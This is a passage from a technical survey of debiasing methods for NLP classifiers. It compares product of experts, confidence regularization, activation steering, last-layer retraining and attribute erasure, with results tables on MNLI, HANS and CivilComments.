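To counteract a shortcut, the offset has to depend on the text. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model, which sees only the features behind the shortcut. For word overlap in MNLI, it was a linear classifier that knew, for example, whether every word of the hypothesis occurred in the premise. They then train the main model as one half of a pair, called a product of experts:

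$$\hat p = \operatorname{softmax}(\ln p + \ln b),$$

where $p$ contains the main model's probabilities for the labels and $b$ those of the bias-only model. The loss depends on $\hat p$, but only the main model learns from it. In use, the main model works alone. If the bias-only model knew nothing except the label shares, this would be the logit-adjusted loss.

With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the right label's logit has a size of one minus the probability of that label. Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5, so that in ordinary training the gradient is 0.5 for every example. If the bias-only model gives the right label 0.9, the two models' combined probability is also 0.9, and the gradient shrinks to 0.1. For an exception to the shortcut, where the bias-only model gives the right label only 0.1, the gradient grows to 0.9. If the shortcut works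 for nine examples in ten, those nine contribute 0.9 in total and the exception contributes 0.9 in the opposite direction, so the main model gains nothing by learning the shortcut.

At this point, weighting each example by one minus the value of $b$ for the right label would have much the same effect. The methods differ more as the main model improves. Once it gives the exception's right label a probability of 0.9, the weighted pull is only 0.09, but in the product the two models' predictions cancel out and the pull is still 0.5.

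Weighting examples and using a product of experts also differ when a cue rules out a label instead of pointing to one. Clark and colleagues added a token to MNLI hypotheses that matched the right label only 3% of the time. The bias-only model could exclude one of the three labels and gave the right one a probability of about 50% in almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. On test data with random tokens, an older type of network scored 68.1% after ordinary training, 70.4% with weights and 77.3% with the product of experts. Training on random tokens from the start gave 78.9%.

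Weights worked at least as well on the natural shortcut in HANS. The table gives BERT's accuracy, with the standard deviations across training runs that Clark and colleagues published with their code.

| Training | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% ± 2.4 | 84.2% |
| Weights | 69.2% ± 3.5 | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% ± 3.7 | 83.0% |
| Product of experts, learned strength | 64.0% ± 3.0 | 84.3% |

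Single runs of the product of experts ranged from 60.6% to 71.5%, so one trained model says little about which method is better.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the shortcut features and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known. When they aren't, the model can overcorrect. In another test, the added token usually indicated the right label, but in a fifth of the examples it was random, and a second token marked those examples. The main model learned to subtract the bias-only model's guess when the second token was present. On test data, it gave an average probability of 22.5% to the label the first token indicated, when 33% would have been neutral. A toxicity filter that overcorrected like this would treat a mention of gay people as a sign that a comment is harmless, and would miss abuse directed at them.

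The version with learned strength multiplies $\ln b$ by a factor that the main model sets for each text. In this test, the factor fell to zero where the token was random, and accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.8%. But the model can also set the factor close to zero everywhere, which amounts to ordinary training. A penalty prevents this, but Clark and colleagues chose its size using the test data, so their results with it are probably too optimistic.

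### Who bears the new errors

Utama and colleagues show how errors shift in paraphrase detection. They compared BERT's F1 scores when using a bias-only model built for a known shortcut and when using their shallow model, which finds easy examples without the shortcut being specified in advance.

| Training | QQP, paraphrases | QQP, other pairs | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
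| Ordinary | 87.9 | 92.9 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
| Product of experts, known shortcut | 84.3 | 91.4 | 50.3 | 61.2 |
| Product of experts, shallow model | 77.4 | 87.7 | 44.1 | 69.4 |

In both cases, the model became much better at recognizing that two questions with the same words can differ in meaning. However, it became worse at recognizing real paraphrases in QQP, and the drop was three times as large with the shallow model. A shallow model probably classifies many examples correctly without relying on the shortcut, so the main model learns less from those examples too. The narrower bias-only model is safer if the shortcut is known.

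### Adjusting the strength

A fixed number $\lambda$ that multiplies $\ln b$ can also set the strength of the correction. If the bias-only model gives the right label 0.9 and the main model is undecided, the pull on the main model toward that label is 0.5 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.25 at $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.1 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.04 at $\lambda = 1.5$.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, weights each SNLI training example by roughly $1/c^{\lambda}$, where $c$ is a hypothesis-only model's confidence in whichever label it prefers and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Despite the title, the method doesn't multiply the two models' probabilities. An example that contradicts the shortcut, such as an entailed hypothesis containing "nobody", therefore gets the same low weight as examples that follow it. At $\lambda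 = 1.5$, accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

The evidence for the benefit is also weak. A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model as often as that model is right. Mathew gives that model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The higher figure can't be correct if all the results come from the same test set, because models that are right 57.7% and 89.1% of the time must agree on at least 46.8% of the pairs. If the lower figure is correct, the drop in agreement would be a real improvement. The comparison of different strengths doesn't help a developer choose one, because its caption describes it as simulated.

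### Softer targets

Product of experts and weighting both reduce what a model learns from easy examples. Confidence regularization, from Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, keeps every example at full weight and changes the answer that the model should give. The developer first trains an ordinary model, the teacher. A second model of the same kind then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities $t_j$ in a softened form:

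$$s_j = \frac{t_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the probability that a bias-only model gives the right label.

Suppose the teacher assigns entailment a probability of 95% and each of the other two labels 2.5%. If the bias-only model assigns entailment 90%, the new targets are 42%, 29% and 29%. If it assigns entailment 10%, the target for entailment falls only to 93%. Entailment remains the most likely label either way, so the model can still learn from the pair, but training does little to make it confident based on word overlap alone.

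| Training of BERT | MNLI | HANS | MNLI, hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 61.1% | 76.8% |
| Product of experts | 82.8% / 83.5% | 69.2% | 79.8% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3% / 84.6% | 69.1% | 78.3% |

The hard examples are those that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Each method has two figures for MNLI because Utama and colleagues trained one model not to rely on word overlap and another not to rely on cues in the hypothesis. They tested the first on HANS and the second on the hard examples.

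Confidence regularization improved results on HANS as much as product of experts did, without the drop in performance on MNLI. On the hard examples, it gained 1.5 points, compared with 3.0 for product of experts. The difference was greatest in paraphrase detection. In Utama and colleagues' experiments with a known shortcut, confidence regularization raised the F1 score for PAWS pairs that aren't paraphrases from 17.6 to 30.9, about half the score that product of experts reached. The F1 score for real paraphrases stayed at 49.0. So the method can avoid moving errors to other examples partly because it corrects less.

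The method has no strength setting to tune, which is useful when there is no test set for the shortcut, but it requires an additional full training run for the teacher model.

### Constraints on the whole set of predictions

A developer can also leave the model alone and set a limit on its predictions as a group. Zhao and colleagues did this for their image models. The constraint requires men's predicted share of each activity to be within 5 points of $b^*$, their share in the training data:

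$$b^* - 0.05 \;\le\; \frac{\text{predicted men}}{\text{predicted men} + \text{predicted women}} \;\le\; b^* + 0.05.$$

Among all sets of predictions that meet these limits, the goal is to find the one with the highest total score. An exact search would have to consider all the images together, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it:

1. Predict each image separately, using the model's scores minus the current penalties, which start at zero.
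2. Calculate the predicted share for each activity. Where it is outside the limits, raise the penalty on the combination that is too common.
3. Repeat until every share is within its limits, or for at most 100 rounds.

| Task | Mean amplification | Performance | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities in photographs | 0.042 → 0.025 | 24.14% → 24.01% | 149 → 102 |
| Objects in COCO | 0.040 → 0.021 | 45.40% → 45.38% | 38 → 16 |

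Performance hardly changed, but more than half of the amplification remained. The limits allow shares to differ from those in the training data by up to 5 points, and many shares were still outside the limits after the last round. Men's share of the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, compared with 33% in the training data.

Zhao and colleagues report overall performance, which doesn't show whose predictions became wrong. Removing amplification can either reduce or increase the errors for a group. The invented toxicity filter used earlier flagged 240 of 1,000 comments about religion, 60 of them wrongly, and missed 20 of the 200 toxic ones. A constraint that allows only 200 flags removes the amplification for this group by making the filter release the 40 flagged comments with the lowest scores. If all 40 are harmless, the errors fall from 80 to 40. If they are a typical mix of the flagged comments,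 30 of them are toxic. The filter then wrongly flags 50 comments and misses 50, so the errors rise to 100 and more abuse of religious people stays online.

The method also needs a large batch of texts and, for a text classifier, each text's group. It assumes that the batch resembles the training data. If an attack on a religious group raises the actual share of toxic texts to 40%, a 20% limit makes the filter miss at least half of them.

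### Calibrating prompted classifiers

A prompted classifier has no training shares to subtract, but it can favour a label because of the label's name. Contextual calibration, a method from 2021, works like logit adjustment but takes the shares from the model's output when the usual prompt contains a text with no content, such as "N/A". In the earlier example with the labels "convert" and "currency", this output would show the two-logit advantage of "convert". Subtracting that advantage raises the probability of "currency" from 27% to 73%, which reverses the answer.

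The correction is the same for every text with that prompt, so it can't remove a skew that depends on the text. If a model is more likely to diagnose a disease when the patient is a man, a constant offset changes the diagnoses of both men and women but not the difference between their logits.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, tested a constant offset on Llama 3.1 8B, which they used to decide from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient had each of 16 diseases. Changing the patient's gender in the prompt, which should not affect these diagnoses, altered the answer in 25.1% of cases overall and 53.5% for hypertension. A small offset towards "Yes" corrected 219 predictions but made 274 correct ones wrong. An offset ten times as large corrected 1,198 and made 4,015 wrong. Every strength they tried, in either direction, made more predictions wrong than it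 corrected. However, they used one offset for all 16 diseases. Contextual calibration would estimate one for each prompt, so it might do better than this test suggests.

### Using the model's internal activations

Sakib and colleagues' own method decides separately for each document whether to shift the logits. It reads the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, but changes only the scores of the answers. An output layer normally turns the last layer's vector into logits. Applying it to the earlier layers as well shows how the preference between "Yes" and "No" develops inside the model. The method compares an early layer, where a preference first emerges, with the last one:

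- If both favour the same answer and the preference has clearly grown, the method pushes the logits further towards it.
- If both favour "Yes" but the preference has grown little, it pushes towards "No".
- In all other cases, it leaves the prediction alone.

The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct predictions wrong. These percentages overstate the benefit because the model was already right most of the time. Judging by the published totals, the method corrected about 390 predictions and made about 190 wrong. Only 0.1% of the correct "Yes" answers became wrong, so nearly all the new errors must have been on records of patients who did not have the disease, where the correct answer was "No".

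The share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension. For two diseases, the share rose by more than 3 points and the method broke many more predictions than it fixed, so a hospital would have to check each diagnosis separately. The method's strength also needs tuning with labelled examples, because the setting that worked best on these summaries did slightly more harm than good in a task about drug use, where a stronger setting helped.

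Two methods that change the model's activations achieved little on the discharge summaries. Contrastive activation addition adds a fixed vector to one layer, calculated from pairs of prompts that differ in the unwanted behaviour. FairSteer adds a vector only when a small classifier detects bias in the activations. On the 70% of documents not reserved for training these two methods, contrastive activation addition corrected 3 more predictions than it made wrong and FairSteer corrected 19 more, compared with 146 for Sakib and colleagues' method. Instructions in the prompt did worse. Asking for an objective assessment made 83 more predictions wrong than it corrected, and asking the model to reason step by step made almost half of the correct predictions wrong.

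In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) permanently change some of a model's activations. They first look for words that lead the model to predict a person's group with confidence, using sentences such as "The gender of this sensitive person is". For Llama 3.1, the strongest adjectives for gender included "gentle" and "nurturing". They then calculate how much each input to the output layer contributes to the bias. One version finds inputs that make the model more confident about a person's group, and the other finds inputs that make it describe groups differently. They hold the highest-scoring inputs at a constant value, so these no longer vary with the text.

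They tested this on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. Some questions are ambiguous because the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". The other questions can be answered from the text.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Ambiguous | Answer in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54.5% | 91.2% |
| Instruction added to the prompt | 75.1% | 86.1% |
| Activations fixed, first version | 66.5% | 88.9% |
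| Activations fixed, second version | 74.5% | 89.0% |

The second version removed almost half of the errors on ambiguous questions, but errors on questions with a clear answer rose by about a quarter, from 8.8% to 11.1%. The instruction removed about as many errors on ambiguous questions but added more on clear ones. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, though, the instruction had higher average accuracy across the two kinds of question than either version of the method. It also requires no access to the model's internals.

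Lin and colleagues also tested their method on StereoSet and WinoBias, which cover stereotypes about occupations, but not on a classification task such as detecting toxic comments. A toxicity test would need to include comments where a person's group is relevant, because the method uses the same inputs for every prompt. A filter that responds less to mentions of religion may stop flagging harmless comments about Muslims, but it may also miss an insult that is offensive only because of the religion it targets.

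## Data-side and training-side methods compared on the same tests

Researchers usually test a new debiasing method with their own models, groups and settings, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. Ravuru and Srivastava ran six methods on both toxicity detection and natural language inference, and the method that did best on toxicity detection did not help on inference. Two of the six don't fit neatly into either the data-side or the training-side group. Last-layer retraining balances the data but changes only the classification head, while attribute erasure edits the model's internal vectors.

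### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the real signal. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this with images of waterbirds and landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background (water or land) matched the bird. The network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% when the background was plain grey. The network could recognize the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

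Their remedy has four steps:

1. Train the whole model on the original data with ERM.
2. Assemble a small set of examples in which all groups are equally large, preferably from data the model hasn't trained on.
3. Run these examples through the model without changing its weights, and save the final vectors.
4. Discard the old classification head and fit a new one to the saved vectors by logistic regression.

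Only the small set needs group labels, and the last step takes minutes on one graphics processor. For BERT on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, but average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. On MultiNLI, where the groups depend on negation words, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7% and average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Group DRO, which used group labels for the whole training set, had about the same worst-group accuracy on CivilComments and was 3 points higher on MultiNLI.

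The new head can use only the features the encoder has kept. In artificial images where an easy digit always indicated the label, Kirichenko and colleagues could not fully recover a much harder signal, the difference between a car and a truck. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features from all layers instead, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

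### Erasing an attribute

Attribute erasure tries to make a group unrecognizable in the model's vectors. *LEACE* (2023), named after its method, least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at an attribute $Z$ exactly when every group has the same mean vector:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=z] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every group } z.$$

One half of the proof is short. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be with each group's mean in place of the individual vectors. If the means are equal, nothing remains to tell the groups apart. To achieve this with the smallest average change, the method replaces each vector $x$ with

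$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. The matrix $W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, this removes at most one direction.

Equal means across the whole dataset don't guarantee equal treatment within an occupation. Suppose each vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and the second is 1 for women and 0 for men. Half of the people are women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. The method makes the second number constant, but it also subtracts 0.3 from the women's first number and adds 0.3 to the men's. The first number now averages 0.5 for both genders, but it is 0.7 for a female nurse and 1.3 for a male nurse. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts this global constraint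 with one that applies separately within each class of the task.

The original test used BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios. After erasure, the root mean square TPR gap between women and men fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap rose to 15.8 points, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a network with more nonlinear layers could still recover the attribute.

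### How UNMASK finds shortcuts

Both methods need to know which attribute to correct for. UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava built, looks for candidates automatically:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false, for example whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. Qwen3-32B checks the code, and a program merges near-duplicates.
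2. The program tests how strongly each pattern goes with each label. A link must be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and must reappear in the 30% of examples set aside for this purpose. The ten patterns with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision remain.
3. The researchers check whether the classifier predicts a pattern's usual label too often when that label is wrong. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the probability of the associated label drops significantly and by more than 3 percentage points on average.
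4. Each surviving pattern divides the training data into groups by label and by whether the pattern is present. The researchers make these groups equally large and pool them across patterns.

For MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 candidates, and 172 of them remained going into the statistical tests. One run cost less than $10 in language model fees. A person checked 100 accepted edits from the two tasks and found that 94 still had the correct label.

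The edits test reliance better than a correlation does, but they can miss reliance on rare patterns. In MNLI, the pattern most strongly linked to a label was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Neither BERT nor RoBERTa met the threshold for relying on it. Removing it still lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, more than removing either of two patterns that BERT was judged to use. Only 27 edited pairs were available, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

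Sentiment analysis served as a control because words such as "excellent" and "terrible" correlate strongly with the labels of film reviews but are part of the task. The system found ten such patterns in each of two datasets, and 13 of the 20 occurred often enough to test. By the system's criterion, BERT relied on none of them, with average changes of less than one percentage point. Since the edits had to preserve the sentiment, this means that BERT responded similarly when other words expressed the same sentiment. Last-layer retraining on these patterns still barely changed accuracy on IMDB reviews (from 92.1% to 91.9%), while erasing them reduced it to 72.2%. The control used one model and one random seed.

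On CivilComments, six of the ten patterns contained identity terms, which together covered all eight annotated identities except male and female. Another pattern was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing it lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 67 points, the largest effect of all. But insults often do make a comment toxic, and the test only measures what the classifier relies on, so a developer still has to review the list and decide which patterns it shouldn't use. The system also can't find shortcuts that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as a topic or a writing style.

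### Why the ranking reverses

The table compares methods that use these patterns. It shows worst-group accuracy on CivilComments and overall accuracy on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. Results are averages over three training runs.

| Method | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.0% | 55.7% | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.8% | 72.1% | No gain | No gain |
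| Same groups, all layers retrained | 67.0% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 76.7% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 78.0% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 64.7% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| Erasure of the patterns | 65.4% | 64.6% | 57.3% | 71.6% |

On CivilComments, last-layer retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%, while average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%. The worst-group result matched the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with human group labels. Product of experts, which trains the main model alongside a bias-only model, reached 65.96%. On HANS, the version with group weights gained 12.58 points. Last-layer retraining brought no gain on HANS and lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points.

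Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to where the shortcuts are. In CivilComments, identity terms are all associated with one label, and the encoder already separates toxic from harmless comments fairly well, so a new head can correct the weights. In MNLI, the patterns involve grammar and are associated with three different labels, which a new head on a frozen encoder can't correct for. Consistent with this, retraining all of BERT's layers, including the encoder, with the same groups raised its HANS score by 4.4 points.

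Label imbalance probably explains part of the difference too. Balancing the groups makes half of the retraining comments toxic, so the new head flags more comments, which should help the worst group under ERM, toxic comments that mention Christians. MNLI's labels are already balanced, so the same step has less to correct. A comparison in the paper supports this explanation. Last-layer retraining still reached 68.2% when the researchers defined the groups by a filtered list of words typical of one label, which contained insults but no identity terms. This was a gain of 9.2 points, compared with 12.9 using UNMASK's groups.

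Last-layer retraining can work for natural language inference. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to raise accuracy in the worst negation group in MultiNLI by 8.8 points, whereas in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment BERT's accuracy in a group of this kind fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained on held-out data balanced for this one shortcut. UNMASK pools several patterns and takes its groups from training data, which Kirichenko and colleagues had found to work less well. A closer copy of Kirichenko and colleagues' procedure was also unstable, with BERT's accuracy on MNLI ranging from 51.5% to 79.7% over three random seeds.

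Product of experts didn't solve HANS either. Even with group weights, BERT correctly rejected entailment in only 19% of the pairs where the hypothesis was an unbroken sequence of words from the premise. The 65.0% average has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

Erasure lowered BERT's score on MNLI, a natural language inference test, by about 15 points. Word overlap helps predict entailment, so removing everything that correlates linearly with overlap probably also removed useful information.

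### How the errors move

The best choice of patterns also depends on the training method. On CivilComments, UNMASK's groups gave the best result with last-layer retraining, but a simple list of words linked to toxicity did better with product of experts (69.3% in the worst group, compared with 66.0%).

Ravuru and Srivastava broke these results down by identity and label. They compared product of experts using UNMASK's patterns with the average of three simpler ways of finding patterns, two of them word lists. With UNMASK's patterns, the filter was 0.1 to 6.1 points more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, but 0.9 to 5.9 points less accurate on toxic comments about each. It had learned to give less weight to identity terms, so it wrongly flagged fewer harmless mentions but missed more abuse aimed at the same people.

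Average accuracy across all 16 groups was almost the same (77.6%, compared with 78.1% for the plain word list). The number of errors depends on how common toxic comments are. In the test data, 23% of comments that mention Muslims are toxic. If the filter's false positive rate on these comments fell by 3 percentage points and its false negative rate rose by 3 points, then out of 1,000 such comments it would wrongly flag about 23 fewer harmless ones and miss about 7 more toxic ones.

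### Earlier comparisons and their tests

The ranking of methods can also reverse when the fairness metric changes. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) measured the TPR gap in Bias in Bios in two ways. The statistical measure compares real biographies of women and men, while the causal measure changes the gender words in the same biography. When they set the weights of all gender words in a simple classifier to zero, the causal gap disappeared, but most occupations still had a statistical gap because other words also indicated gender. Resampling and reweighting did best on the statistical measure, and training on gender-swapped copies did best on the causal one. Combining the two kinds of method gave the best overall results.

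*On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan, 2023) compared remedies for bias in toxicity classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. It found that the most effective remedy was to correct the over-representation of some identities by swapping identity terms, so that every group appeared in the same contexts. For RoBERTa, the gap in true positive rates between religious groups fell from 16 percentage points to 0.3. Its AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one, rose from 0.851 to 0.873.

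Generating extra toxic comments to balance the labels produced more false positives and lowered the AUC to 0.842. Removing the directions associated with religion after fine-tuning reduced the gap to zero, but only because the classifier was then close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.523.

Elsafoury and colleagues made their test set with the same swapping procedure they used for their best training set, which gives swapping an advantage. Swapping also equalized the number of comments per group and the share that were toxic, so the experiment can't show that over-representation was the main problem.

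In *A Trip Towards Fairness*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2023) compared corpus selection with later debiasing in generative models. BLOOM's developers had selected its pretraining sources partly to limit bias. On StereoSet, where 50% is ideal, the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM preferred stereotypical completions 62.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% for an OPT model of similar size. After OPT was trained further on sentences with altered demographic terms, its figure fell to 64.5%, still above BLOOM's.

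Ranaldi and colleagues suggest that selecting training data carefully may be more worthwhile, but they also found BLOOM weaker on many tasks. On MNLI, BLOOM scored 42% and OPT 87%, although on sentiment BLOOM scored 87% and OPT 56%. The comparison is only indirect evidence about text classification, because the models differ in more than their corpora and StereoSet doesn't measure a classifier's errors.

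### From BERT to larger models

Ravuru and Srivastava tested only the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which have slightly more than 100 million parameters each. RoBERTa's pretraining is stronger, so comparing the two gives a first indication of its effect. On HANS, RoBERTa scored 22 points higher than BERT before debiasing, and the best method's gain fell from 12.6 points to 4.1. On CivilComments, RoBERTa scored 3 points lower than BERT before debiasing and gained 16.5 points from last-layer retraining. Better pretraining seems to help with grammar but not necessarily with the link between identity and toxicity, which also occurs in pretraining text.

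Results from larger models fit this pattern on natural language inference. When Sun and colleagues rebalanced the data for Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on HANS rose by about 3 points. A developer who fine-tunes a large model should therefore expect smaller gains against simple grammatical shortcuts than the BERT figures suggest, and should measure identity-related errors on that model directly. The ranking of methods may not carry over either, since it changed between two tasks on the same model.

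The procedures themselves scale more easily. The first two steps of UNMASK don't involve the classifier, and last-layer retraining takes little compute for any model whose internal vectors are available. *LEACE* applies erasure to models with up to 30 billion parameters, but only to remove information about parts of speech.

The drawbacks below were measured in different experiments, so their sizes are rough and can't be used to rank the methods. Most of these methods also need some validation data with group labels to choose settings.

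| Method | Group labels needed for training | Computation | Change in average accuracy | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling groups | All training examples | Less than ordinary training | Depends on how much data is left | Discards too many useful examples |
| Swapping identity terms | None, but lists of terms | Longer training on more data | Little or none | A swap changes the correct label |
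| Group DRO | All training examples | Several full runs to find settings | −3.7 points (CivilComments), −1.0 (MultiNLI) | Stops helping once the model fits all the training data |
| Just Train Twice | None | Two training runs | −1.5 points (CivilComments), −3.8 (MultiNLI) | Repeats mislabelled examples |
| Product of experts | None, but a bias-only model | Ordinary training plus a small model | −0.9 points (MNLI) | Overcorrects and misses real signals |
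| Confidence regularization | None, but a bias-only model | Two full runs plus a small model | About zero (MNLI) | Corrects too little |
| Logit adjustment | None, only label shares | Almost none | Falls if the rare label stays rare | Leaves shortcuts in place |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | Ordinary training plus minutes | −4.9 points (CivilComments), −0.7 (MultiNLI) | The encoder lacks the necessary information |
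| Last-layer retraining with UNMASK | None | The same, plus language model fees | −1.6 points (CivilComments) | Misses patterns that code can't express |
| Attribute erasure | Examples used to calculate the edit | One pass through the data | −2.0 points (Bias in Bios), about −15 (MNLI) | Removes useful information or leaves gaps within a class |
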